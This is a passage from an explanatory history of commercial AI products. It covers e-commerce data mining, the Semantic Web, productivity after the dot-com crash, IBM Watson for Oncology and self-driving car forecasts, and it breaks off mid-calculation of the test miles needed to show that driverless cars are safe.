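Blue Martini Software sold retailers a system for running online shops, with data-mining tools built in. Its researchers Ansari, Kohavi and colleagues (2000), in *Integrating E-Commerce and Data Mining*, called e-commerce a "killer domain" for data mining because it offered everything data mining needed. Four years later, Kohavi, Mason and colleagues (2004), in *Lessons and Challenges from Mining Retail E-Commerce Data*, reported on projects for more than twenty clients, in which most of the difficulties had little to do with learning algorithms.

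Many misleading patterns in online shops' data came from how the data was collected. One shop seemed to have a very large number of female customers, including many with men's names, because its registration form had "female" already selected. On another site, orders appeared to follow visits by five hours because the servers recording visits and orders were set to different time zones. Between 5% and 40% of visits to busy shopping sites came from automated programs, which distorted any analysis of how customers behaved.

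Such errors can produce convincing but false findings. In a data-mining competition, several teams concluded that customers who agreed to receive emails from a shop were heavy spenders, which seemed plausible because loyal customers might do both. The teams had mistaken a coincidence for a pattern. The shop had stopped ticking the email box by default on the day it announced a $10 discount on every purchase, so fewer people agreed to emails while the discount was reducing the size of orders.

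Even correct data can mislead. Kohavi and colleagues found that customers who bought only online spent less on average than those who also used a retailer's other channels, although they spent more in every group with the same number of purchases. These invented figures show how this can happen:

| Customers | Few purchases | Many purchases | Average for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online only | 90 people, $60 each | 10 people, $600 each | $114 |
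| Online and shops | 50 people, $50 each | 50 people, $500 each | $275 |

The online-only group has a lower average because it contains fewer frequent buyers. A retailer that looked only at the last column might conclude that its website attracted poor customers.

Integration was the next problem. Blue Martini's system could move data from a client's website and call centre into a database for analysis within days, compared with months using ordinary tools, but connecting it to the client's other systems took as much work as ever. Kohavi and colleagues concluded that companies should plan data collection for analysis from the start. They had an interest in this advice because they had designed a product that did this, but their examples support it well.

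Business users mostly wanted basic reports. Many clients could not say what they wanted to find out and asked for interesting insights. Analysis also had to wait, often for months, until the website and call centre were working properly. Kohavi and colleagues learned to show clients some early findings, which usually prompted a long list of questions.

A finding was useful only if somebody could act on it. Knowing that heavy spenders tend to buy blue shirts is little help to a website that cannot tell whether a new visitor is a heavy spender. If visitors from Google tend to buy blue shirts, the site can show them blue shirts at once. One client could not act on more than 100 customer groups because its mailing company used two-digit codes for them. An unnamed car manufacturer increased revenue by 30% after changing its website on Blue Martini's advice, but Kohavi and colleagues admit that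 the return on many other findings was hard to measure.

### Software agents and the Semantic Web

Other researchers hoped that software would soon do people's online errands. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, James Hendler, Ora Lassila and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, imagined a brother and sister whose software agents arrange their mother's physiotherapy. The agents find a well-rated clinic near her home that accepts her insurance, then fit the appointments into the family's calendars.

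Agents at the time could not interpret ordinary web pages well enough to do this. The Semantic Web was meant to solve the problem by having website owners publish facts in a standard three-part form, such as (Elm Clinic, accepts, Acme Insurance). If another site stated that Acme Insurance covered the mother, an agent could combine the two facts to infer that she could go to Elm Clinic. Like expert systems, this approach relied on people describing their knowledge by hand, and it needed millions of website owners to do so consistently.

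Most had little reason to make the effort, since agents and their users would get the benefit. Some sellers had reason to resist. In 1995, Andersen Consulting released BargainFinder, an agent that compared CD prices, and several online music shops blocked it. Comparison sites later became a good business by charging shops for the customers they sent.

The Semantic Web also survived in a more modest form. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo introduced Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling things like prices, reviews and opening hours. Many websites adopted it because search engines could show this information in their results, which might attract more visitors. Schema.org did not bring the general-purpose agents described in the 2001 article. Language models can now read ordinary web pages, so newer agents depend much less on such labels.

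### Why some products lasted

HNC's success suggests that machine-learning products lasted where customers already received the data and could measure the result in money. A bank knows how much it loses to fraud and receives every transaction anyway. HNC also sold e-commerce software called "Intelligent Response", which searched documents and made recommendations. It was one of four main product groups at the end of 2000, according to HNC Software's *HNC's Business as of December 31, 2000*. A year later HNC had dropped it, while fraud detection was still growing. However, demand for all e-commerce software was collapsing, so HNC may have dropped it more because of the market than because of the product.

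Speech recognition is a partial counterexample. Probably few people who bought Dragon's program for their own computers calculated what it saved them, and they had to supply the data themselves by speaking. The program still outlasted two owners. Its users saw every mistake on the screen within seconds, which may have been as useful as a financial result. Hospitals fit the original explanation better, since dictation software could reduce what they paid typists.

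The failure of Net Perceptions, which sold recommendation software, is harder to explain. Online shops recorded every purchase, and they could measure the extra sales from recommendations by showing them to a random half of their visitors. Yet the company sold little more to established retailers in 2001 than in 2000. The economic slowdown probably contributed, but the use of recommendations kept growing at large retailers such as Amazon.

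A likely reason is that banks needed an outside supplier more than large retailers did. A single bank sees only the fraud on its own cards, but HNC could train a model on transactions from many banks. A large retailer has enough purchases to find useful patterns alone, and would rather not help its competitors by sharing its data. It can also test changes on its own website and keep the whole gain. Kohavi had left Blue Martini for Amazon by the time he and his colleagues published their lessons in 2004.

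## Internet use and productivity after the crash

Americans' online spending rose in every year of the crash. Online retail sales more than tripled between 2000 and 2005, although the Nasdaq was lower at the end of 2005 than at the end of 2000.

The sales figures below come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales*, and the index values come from *Stock Prices and Yields*, a table in the bureau's statistical yearbook. The figures for business technology spending come from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software*. Those for output per hour, the usual measure of labour productivity, come from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity growth* and exclude farming. The Census Bureau has figures on household internet access for only three of the six years.

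| Year | Nasdaq at year end | Online retail sales | Households with internet access | Business technology spending | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2,471 | $27.2 billion | 41.5% | $451 billion | 3.3% |
| 2001 | 1,950 | $33.5 billion | 50.4% | $424 billion | 2.7% |
| 2002 | 1,336 | $43.5 billion | – | $389 billion | 4.3% |
| 2003 | 2,003 | $55.7 billion | 54.7% | $398 billion | 3.8% |
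| 2004 | 2,175 | $70.3 billion | – | $422 billion | 2.9% |
| 2005 | 2,205 | $88.8 billion | – | $446 billion | 2.2% |

Annual growth in online sales slowed from 42% in the first quarter of 2001 to 11% in the third quarter, then recovered to more than 25%. The number of households with broadband rose from 9.9 million in September 2001 to 22.4 million in October 2003, according to the ESA, the statistics agency of the Commerce Department.

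Online shops accounted for only 2.4% of retail sales at the end of 2005, MediaPost reported in *E-Commerce Sales Increase 25%* (2006). Electronic trade between companies was far larger. It made up 26.7% of manufacturers' shipments in 2005, and the U.S. Census Bureau noted that this share had risen substantially for four years in a row. But not all of this trade was a result of the internet, because wholesalers, at least, relied overwhelmingly on private ordering systems of a kind that predated the web.

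Business technology spending fell by 14% between 2000 and 2002, mostly because prices fell. Adjusted for prices, it fell by about 3%, according to growth rates in DBnomics' *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software*. Companies spent 1% less in 2005 than in 2000 but got about a third more equipment and software. That increase counts a faster computer at the same price as more equipment, so it depends on how statisticians judge quality. A vendor could therefore have had five years without growth while its customers used more technology every year.

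After the crash, output per hour grew by an average of 3.2% a year from 2001 to 2005, compared with 2.8% in the previous five years. It grew fastest in 2002, when technology spending was at its lowest.

### Electric motors and factory layout

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David offered an explanation for such delays. Economists were puzzled that computers had raised productivity so little, and he pointed out that American factories had used electric motors for decades before gaining much from them.

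In a factory that ran on steam or water power, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. When factories first bought electric motors, many used them for "group drive", in which each motor turned one section of the old shafts. This saved some energy but did not change the building or the order of the work.

The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy shafts, or walls strong enough to hold them, so companies could build lighter, single-storey plants. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, which moved materials through the plant faster, and they could change one department without stopping the others. But companies had little reason to replace old factories that still worked, and many waited until the 1920s, when electricity had become cheaper and investment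 was booming.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, show that productivity growth in American manufacturing rose suddenly after 1919. Output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Over the same decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

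Electricity was probably not the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to organise work better, and David and Wright think electrification and the change in the labour market reinforced each other. *Gains from factory electrification* gives more direct evidence by comparing individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Those that electrified raised productivity and output relative to those that did not. However, the study attributes delays in adoption to electricity transmission and finance as well as to old buildings.

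### The productivity J-curve

Electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use but only after changing how they work. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that the cost of these changes also distorts productivity statistics. They start from the standard formula:

**productivity growth = growth in output − growth in inputs**

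Inputs are mainly labour and capital, each weighted by its share of output. Statisticians count a new computer as capital, but they mostly miss the time employees spend learning to use it and redesigning their work. The formula leaves out the asset this time produces, first as something the company has made and later as something it uses.

Suppose a company uses $10 million of labour and capital a year to make $10 million of goods. In year 1 it moves a tenth of these resources to training and redesign, so it makes $9 million of goods and builds up know-how that cost $1 million. In year 2 all of them go back to making goods, and the company makes $11 million worth. If the know-how loses a fifth of its value each year and investors require a 10% return on it, using it costs $0.3 million a year.

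| Year | Goods | Know-how created | Inputs that statisticians count | Cost of using know-how | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | 0 | $10 million | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | $11 million | 0 | $10 million | $0.3 million | 110 | 107 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 22%, forming a J shape. The company was never less productive than before, and its real improvement was 7%. If it later spent a steady amount on training every year, the initial understatement and later overstatement of productivity would eventually cancel out.

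This could help explain the rise in productivity in 2002. When a company cancels its redesign projects and sends staff back to ordinary work, its measured output per hour rises at once. Layoffs may have had a similar effect, and the national figures cannot separate the two.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate companies' unmeasured assets. When a company's market value exceeds the cost of replacing its measured assets, they treat part of the difference as know-how and other hidden capital. This is reasonable when share prices are about right, but in a bubble, researchers using this method could mistake overpricing for know-how. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that productivity was 11.3% higher than the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. Software accounted for more of the effect than hardware, and AI's contribution was still small.

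### AI in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues looked for a J-curve in individual factories and companies. They used Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021, before generative AI spread, so the AI was mostly for tasks such as machine vision, sales forecasting and predictive maintenance. Even in 2021, only 22.8% of plants used any AI, they reported in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026).

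They estimated the early effect on productivity in three ways. Each figure is for an increase of one standard deviation in AI use, a standard measure of how much plants or companies differ:

| Comparison | Effect on productivity |
|---|---|
| Plants that used more AI with otherwise similar plants, 2021 | −1.3% |
| The same businesses over time, 2012 to 2017 | About −2% |
| Plants that used more AI because they did not lack AI expertise, 2021 | −44% |

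The third estimate is an attempt to isolate the effect of AI on productivity. Well-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI, in which case a simple comparison would understate the harm. Plants whose managers reported a lack of AI expertise used less AI, so McElheran and colleagues used the managers' answers to find plants that had adopted it for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. This works only if AI expertise affects productivity solely through AI use. Several checks support that assumption but cannot prove it. The result also applies to only about 3% of plants, many of which had little digital data to train AI on. The first two estimates are a better guide for a typical plant.

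Statistical error did not fully explain the losses. Plants that adopted AI accumulated unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Plants at least 25 years old did worst. Many of them had dropped useful routines, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure those workers knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that dropping these routines could explain about half of the older plants' losses.

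Companies that had adopted AI by 2017 then grew faster until 2021 in jobs, sales and output per hour. That fits the rising part of the J-curve, but the comparison leaves out companies that had closed by 2021, including any that failed partly because of AI. The data also cannot show when the gains outweighed the early losses, or whether they did so for most companies. Buyers should plan for a period of lower output, but vendors cannot use the J-curve as proof that a disappointing product will bring gains later.

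### Were the internet's gains brief?

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that the internet raised productivity growth for only about a decade. On his account, companies gained a great deal by replacing paper with networked computers, but they could make this change only once and had largely finished by the mid-2000s. Later products such as smartphones changed leisure more than work.

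The official figures fit his timing. Output per hour grew by 1.1% in 2006 and by an average of only 0.8% a year from 2011 to 2018. Growth had averaged 2.7% for 25 years after 1948, according to the Federal Reserve's *Change in Output per Hour, 1948-2007*. David and Wright suggest that the factory improvements of the 1920s began a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s, so electricity may have had a much longer effect than the internet. The slowdown was international. Productivity growth fell after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries, as Syverson (2022) showed in slides also called *The Productivity J-Curve*.

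Hidden investment explains little of the productivity slowdown. The estimates by Brynjolfsson and colleagues imply that official figures understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017, while growth in output per hour had dropped by about 1.7 points compared with 1996 to 2004. Syverson found in 2017 that the value of free online services missing from official statistics was also probably too small to account for the slowdown.

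Gordon's description of the past therefore fits the years after 2004 better than the J-curve does, but it is weaker as a forecast. In 1918 an economist could have pointed to three decades of slow growth in manufacturing productivity and wrongly concluded that electric motors would raise it little further.

### Perez on crashes and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez gives the crash itself a role in technological revolutions. Her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* describes five such revolutions since 1771: mechanised cotton mills, steam and railways, steel and electricity, cars and mass production, and information technology. In each, Wang and Chen note, a period of financial exuberance that she calls installation comes before the technology's full benefits.

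During installation, investors pour money into new companies and infrastructure, and share prices stop reflecting profits. A crash ruins many of them, but the infrastructure remains. In the deployment period that follows, companies that make and use the technology have more influence over investment than speculators do, and the benefits spread widely. Perez argues that this happens only if governments first restrain finance and create conditions in which ordinary businesses want to invest.

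The years after 2000 fit part of this theory, since households and companies kept adopting the internet and later put the surplus fibre to use. But Perez later treated the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis as two parts of the same turning point, and she did not think full deployment had followed. In a 2024 article for Project Syndicate, she argued that AI is part of the information revolution that began in the 1970s, not a new revolution. If so, her theory gives little support to the idea that AI must crash before it can have a golden age, because the crash that divides the two periods has already happened.

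The theory is also very hard to test. Perez derived it from five cases, so those cases cannot also confirm it, and the length of the turning point varies between them. She selected technologies that had transformed the economy, whereas Goldfarb and Kirsch also examined inventions that never caused a boom. Electricity also fits the theory awkwardly. Perez dates its deployment to roughly 1895 to the First World War, but American manufacturing productivity grew slowly in that period and surged in the 1920s, before the crash of 1929. She could attribute those gains to mass production, the next revolution on her list, and David and Wright agree that assembly lines contributed. But if a gain can count towards either of two overlapping revolutions, the theory rules out very little.

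### From licences to subscriptions

While economists debated these delays, companies had become much less willing to pay for new technology. In May 2003 the writer Nicholas Carr argued in *IT Doesn't Matter*, a Harvard Business Review article, that a resource gives a company an advantage only if competitors cannot get it. Railways and electricity had once given early users an advantage, but they became ordinary costs once everyone had them. Carr thought information technology had reached the same stage. He advised companies to spend less, let others try new products first, and worry more about failures and security than about missed opportunities.

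John Seely Brown and John Hagel replied that companies gain from the new ways of working that technology makes possible, not from the technology alone. The research on electric motors and the J-curve supports this view. A competitor can buy the same computers in a week, but it may need years to retrain its staff and reorganise their work. Carr's advice was still sensible for companies that had bought software without planning such changes.

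Cautious buyers also had reason to dislike the way business software was usually sold. A customer paid a large upfront licence fee, bought servers, hired consultants to install the program, and then paid a yearly support fee. With a subscription, the vendor ran the software on its own computers and the customer paid for each user.

A hypothetical company has 100 salespeople. A licence costs $150,000, servers and installation cost $100,000, and support costs $30,000 a year. A subscription to a similar product costs $80,000 a year.

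| Customer stops using the software after | Total cost with a licence | Total cost with a subscription |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $280,000 | $80,000 |
| 3 years | $340,000 | $240,000 |
| 5 years | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 8 years | $490,000 | $640,000 |

The subscription costs more in the long run, but a customer that gives up after a year loses $200,000 less. This matters most to buyers who doubt that their staff will use the product.

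Salesforce, which Marc Benioff and three colleagues founded in San Francisco in 1999, sold customer-tracking software in this way. Its revenue rose from $5.4 million in the year to January 2001 to $96 million in the year to January 2004, and it went public in June 2004. Salesforce had chosen its business model during the boom, before companies cut their budgets, and HNC had been charging banks continuing fees for fraud detection since the 1990s. But a product with a low initial cost was easier to sell when finance departments were examining every large purchase.

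The risk had moved to the vendor. In the example, a vendor that sells a licence receives $180,000 from the customer in the first year, and one that sells a subscription receives $80,000. If winning the customer costs $100,000 in sales and marketing, the subscription vendor is $20,000 short after a year, before the cost of running the software. It makes money only if the customer renews, so it has to care whether people use the product. It also needs more cash the faster it grows. Benioff later recalled that Salesforce came close to running out of money in 2001 and began asking customers to pay for a year or more in advance, which shifted some of the risk back to them.

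Subscriptions became one of the main ways software companies earned money after the crash. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) mentions Microsoft's fees for office software, alongside the targeted advertising that Google and Facebook sold. Subscriptions lowered the starting price of software, but customers still had to pay for the training and reorganisation that determined whether it was worth having.

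## IBM Watson for Oncology, 2011 to 2022

In February 2011 IBM's computer system Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, and won $1 million. IBM's revenue would soon begin a long decline, and the company saw health care as one of the largest markets for its new technology. From about 2014 it sold Watson for Oncology, which doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained to recommend treatments for cancer patients. The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston paid IBM to develop a separate system, which never went into clinical use.

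### What Watson did on *Jeopardy!*

Watson had a large store of text, including encyclopaedias, and no internet connection during the game. It first identified the kind of answer a clue required, such as a person or a city, then searched the text for possible answers and tested each one in many ways. For a clue about a Polish-born scientist with Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, the possible answers might include Marie Curie, Pierre Curie and Linus Pauling, but only Marie Curie fits every part. IBM had trained Watson on thousands of old clues to learn how much weight to give each test. Watson pressed the buzzer only if its best answer was likely enough to be right.

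Winning *Jeopardy!* showed that Watson could find facts in text, which is only a small part of choosing a cancer treatment. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one agreed answer, which somebody has usually written down. Oncology has no equivalent of the thousands of old clues with known answers, because many patients have no agreed best treatment, and even years later nobody can see how the same patient would have done on a different one. A patient's details may also be spread over years of notes full of abbreviations and mistakes, whereas a quiz clue contains everything a contestant gets to know.

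### How doctors trained Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology's recommendations came from doctors' judgement, not from patterns the software found in medical data. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT published in Scientific American, describes a training session for bladder cancer. Three oncologists and five IBM engineers sorted the possible treatments for a series of clinical situations into green (recommended), orange (alternatives) and red (not recommended).

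The doctors had to choose a colour for each option, even when there was little research to guide them. Some choices were easy, but the doctors struggled with patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, because removing the bladder seldom cured them.

The software had also taken in nearly 15 million pages of medical text by December 2015, according to *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role*. But it used this text to find support for its recommendations, not to decide what to recommend. As a result, Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast-cancer surgeon, saw it recommend a drug for some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, though he normally used that drug only when it had. The software cited a study of patients whose cancer had spread.

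Many of the cases used to train Watson for Oncology were hypothetical, according to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), which is based on presentations that Andrew Norden, a senior doctor at IBM's health division, gave in June and July 2017. One or two doctors had trained the software for each type of cancer. IBM had chosen the number of cases, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, without advice from statisticians.

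Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the developers had started with real past cases, but that these did not always reflect the newest treatments. This is a reasonable argument, since doctors can invent cases to cover rare situations and recent drugs. But invented patients have no outcomes, so the software could not learn from them which treatments worked. IBM's marketing gave a different impression. In 2018 a senior vice president at the company said Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data". The head of a New Jersey hospital group believed that the product drew on treatment results from around the world.

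According to the presentations, the software suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, even though bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was part of a test and did not involve a real patient. The presentations did not mention harm to anyone.

Like the expert systems of the 1980s, Watson for Oncology needed constant upkeep by specialists. Mark Kris, its lead trainer, said that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer changed worldwide within a week of one conference presentation. The software took much longer to change because doctors had to add new literature and cases.

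Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. Connecting the software to medical records was expensive, so at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details. IBM said in 2018 that 230 hospitals used the product, but some of them may have used it very little. A doctor at Jupiter had told IBM that the hospital "bought it for marketing" and that it was no use for most cases.

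### The MD Anderson project

MD Anderson's system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, was meant to give doctors at ordinary hospitals the advice of MD Anderson's specialists. The first contract with IBM, from June 2012, covered one group of leukaemia patients. After eight months MD Anderson added five more types of leukaemia, and later lung cancer. MD Anderson (2013), in *The future of cancer treatment and research*, told patients that its doctors would soon be using the system.

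In February 2014 MD Anderson asked the University of Texas System Board of Regents for permission to spend up to $15 million of donations on an outside firm to take the system to other hospitals. MD Anderson reported good early test results, according to the agenda of the board's *Health Affairs Committee* (2014), but it still had to establish whether doctors outside a specialist centre would be willing to use such a tool.

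University auditors published a report on the project in early 2017. By then MD Anderson had spent about $62 million, including almost $40 million on IBM and more than $21 million on the consulting firm PwC, CIO reported. MD Anderson had extended the IBM contract 12 times. Dinsmore's *More Trainwreck Thoughts* quotes contract terms under which IBM would also have received about a third of the value that MD Anderson gained from the system, and at least $450,000 a month ($5.4 million a year), if the system had gone into routine use.

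Donors were supposed to cover much of the cost. Malay Mail (2015) reported that the Malaysian businessman Jho Low gave $50 million. American prosecutors later charged him over the theft of billions of dollars from a Malaysian state fund. *MD Anderson puts IBM Watson project on hold* (Dworetzky, 2017) reported that MD Anderson spent $11.59 million in donations before receiving them. The auditors also found that only one of the seven service agreements they reviewed was competitively bid, and that fees were consistently just below the level that required the board's approval.

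The auditors faulted the project leader, Lynda Chin, for paying suppliers whether or not they had delivered the agreed work. Chin told Xconomy, in *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, that the suppliers had delivered the work, though not exactly as the contracts had described it 18 months earlier. She regarded the project as an experiment and disagreed with the auditors that it should have followed the rules for IT projects. Goals can change during research, but MD Anderson's records were too incomplete to show whether the suppliers had met the new ones.

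The Oncology Expert Advisor never reached patients. MD Anderson changed its medical records software in 2016, and nobody adapted the system to the new format. IBM ended its support that September. According to Ars Technica, staff told the auditors that the lung-cancer version had been nearly 90% accurate in an internal pilot but needed significant updating before testing could resume. These events explain why the project stopped in 2016, but not why the system had failed to reach patients in the previous four years.

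Chin told the auditors that hospitals outside MD Anderson had shown little interest and that security reviews had taken a long time. She later told STAT that the biggest obstacle was a lack of data, because even 10,000 lung-cancer patients were too few to show which small groups responded best to which treatments.

IBM correctly pointed out that the auditors had judged purchasing practices, not the quality of the system. It also said that MD Anderson could probably have deployed the system if it had chosen to. That is hard to reconcile with IBM's own agreement with MD Anderson, which described the system as "not ready for human investigational or clinical use" and is quoted in *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*. The 90% figure is weak evidence, since the auditors were only repeating what staff had told them.

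### What agreement with doctors can show

Most of the research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the percentage of patients for whom the software and a hospital's doctors chose the same treatment. In the best-known study, Manipal Hospitals in India compared the software's advice for 638 breast-cancer patients with the decisions of its tumour board, a group of specialists who discuss cases together. The two agreed 90% of the time. The figures below for Thailand and China come from *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, and the Danish figure comes from STAT.

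| Place | Cancers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Manipal Hospitals, India (638 patients) | Breast | 90% |
| Thailand (590 patients) | Nine types | About 80% |
| China | Lung | 97% |
| China | Breast | 79% |
| Copenhagen, Denmark | Several | About 33% |

Across 26 studies, agreement ranged from 23% to 96%, according to *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*. It was generally lower for older patients, advanced cancers and hospitals with limited access to the recommended treatments. In South Korea, for instance, national insurance did not cover the treatment the software recommended most often for breast cancer. Low agreement could therefore mean that the advice was medically sound but unsuited to the country. The Danish hospital decided not to buy the product, partly because its doctors thought the software gave too much weight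 to American studies.

The agreement rate also depended on how researchers counted matches. The Manipal study counted a match if Watson labeled the doctors' choice either "recommended" or "for consideration". A program that picked two of four possible treatments at random would match the doctors' choice half the time.

More importantly, agreement cannot show whether the software is better or worse than the doctors. Suppose there is one best treatment for each of 100 patients, and the doctors choose it for 70 of them. Two programs agree with the doctors to different degrees:

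| Program agrees with the doctors on | Fewest patients for whom it could be right | Most patients for whom it could be right |
|---|---|---|
| 90 patients | 60 | 80 |
| 60 patients | 30 | 90 |

The first program disagrees with the doctors about ten patients. If the doctors were right about all ten, the program is right about only 60 patients. If the doctors were wrong about all ten and the program was right, it is right about 80. The second program looks much worse in a concordance study but could be more accurate than both the first program and the doctors. A program that always agreed with the doctors might save them time, but it would not change anyone's treatment.

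### The missing trial

Researchers could have tested whether the software helped patients by randomly assigning hospitals to work with or without it, then comparing survival, side effects and quality of life. Assigning whole hospitals is better than assigning individual patients, because a doctor who learns something from the software about one patient may use it to treat the next.

The more often the software and doctors agree, the more patients such a trial needs. Suppose 60% of patients normally survive for five years, and the software changes the treatment of one patient in ten. If it raises survival among those patients to 80%, overall survival rises to 62%. A conventional trial would need about 9,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this, and more if it randomised whole hospitals. A trial limited to patients about whom the software and the doctors disagreed would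 need only about 80 in each group, although researchers would have to screen about 1,600 patients to find them.

By September 2017, IBM had been selling the product for three years without completing a trial of its effects on patients. Nearly all the studies of the software until then came from paying customers or had IBM employees among their authors. Norden dismissed the idea that IBM should have run a trial before selling the software, comparing it to testing parachutes on paratroopers. But software that mostly agrees with doctors can make only a small difference on average, and detecting that, unlike the benefit of a parachute, takes a trial.

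Norden was less confident when he spoke to colleagues at IBM. In June 2017 he told them that the company had designed its concordance studies so that negative results were unlikely. He warned that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best" and might seriously harm the business.

### Doctors who found it useful

Some doctors valued the software even without such evidence. S.P. Somashekhar, who led the Manipal study, said his tumour board had time for only one case in six, and the software could suggest treatments for the others within seconds. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, Uhn Lee said it helped junior doctors challenge their seniors, because everyone could see the survival figures on a screen. Patients there also received a packet of treatment options and articles. An oncologist at Jupiter found the articles supplied by the software helpful, although it had only suggested a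 treatment that he and his colleagues were already considering.

The strongest case for the software came from a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists. Its doctors followed the recommendations nearly 100% of the time. Patients there had the most to gain, because advice from a leading American hospital could well be better than what a general doctor would choose alone. A mistake like the bevacizumab recommendation would also have been most dangerous there, because no specialist was present to notice it. The near-total agreement is weak evidence of quality, since these doctors were taking the software's advice rather than checking it against their own judgment.

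IBM told STAT in 2018 that it had released 11 updates in the previous year and added national guidelines for several cancers. These changes may have fixed some of the problems described in Norden's presentations. Memorial Sloan Kettering maintained that the software offered safe options and that the treating doctor always had to make the decision. At hospitals with experienced oncologists, this requirement made the product safer but less valuable. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand added its own preferred treatments to the software, and its doctors then saw little point in getting their own advice back.

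### The 2022 sale

In 2022 IBM sold its health division's data and software to the private equity firm Francisco Partners, which turned them into a separate company called Merative. The sale included MarketScan, a database of insurance claims that researchers use to study treatments and costs; Micromedex, a drug reference service; and software for storing and viewing medical images. IBM did not list Watson for Oncology among the products.

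Merative continued to sell these products, most of which were older than IBM's health division. MarketScan and Micromedex had belonged to Truven, a health-data company that IBM bought for $2.6 billion in 2016, partly to obtain more patient records for Watson. Customers of these two products paid for data and reference information they already used in their work, and did not need Watson to recommend a treatment.

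## Self-driving cars, 2015 to 2026

While IBM was selling Watson for Oncology, carmakers and technology companies were promising self-driving cars by about 2020. Hardly anyone could buy or ride in one by then, and several well-funded developers later closed or sold their projects. But Waymo, which started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by October 2026 it operated in 15 American cities. The forecasters were right that driverless cars could be built, but their errors were mostly about when the cars would arrive and where people could use them.

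### Five forecasts

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) cites the forecasts below by Nissan, by Nvidia and Audi, and by Elon Musk.

| Forecast | Due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan's chief executive, 2015: Nissan will be ready with autonomous driving | 2020 | Nissan's cars still needed an attentive driver |
| Ford, 2016: a taxi service using cars without steering wheels or pedals | 2021 | Ford had postponed the launch |
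| Nvidia and Audi, 2017: a self-driving car for customers | 2020 | They had not put one on sale |
| General Motors (GM), 2017: a large driverless taxi service | 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise had postponed the launch |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019: over a million cars with full self-driving | 2020 | Tesla's cars still needed an attentive driver |

Companies used "self-driving" for cars that engineers place at quite different levels of automation. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains these levels. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research body funded by American insurers.) At Level 2, the car steers and brakes but a driver must watch the road. A Level 4 car needs no supervision under certain conditions, such as within one part of a city. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere, and nobody has built one.

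Waymo's taxis are Level 4, so they show that driverless taxi services were possible but forecast too early. Musk's forecast was about cars that customers already owned and drove wherever they liked. It has still not come true, and Waymo's success in selected cities is only weak evidence that it will.

Waymo was also far too optimistic. In 2018 it announced plans for up to 20,000 electric Jaguars in the first two years of the cars' production, enough for a million trips a day. In February 2026 it was providing just over 400,000 rides a week, or about 57,000 a day.

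### Why a good demonstration was not enough

Dangerous situations are rare, so a car can drive well for a long time and still be unsafe. In 2013 Americans suffered 77 reported injuries for every 100 million miles driven, according to the research organisation RAND, or one every 1.3 million miles. A self-driving car that injured someone every 100,000 miles would be 13 times as dangerous, yet it could complete an average of 10,000 ten-mile demonstrations between injuries.

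Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. If *r* is the number of deaths per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without a death is about e^(−rn). American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that a self-driving car is no worse, testers need enough miles that a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of getting through them without a death:

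**e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = 3.0 ÷ r = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 = about 275 million miles**

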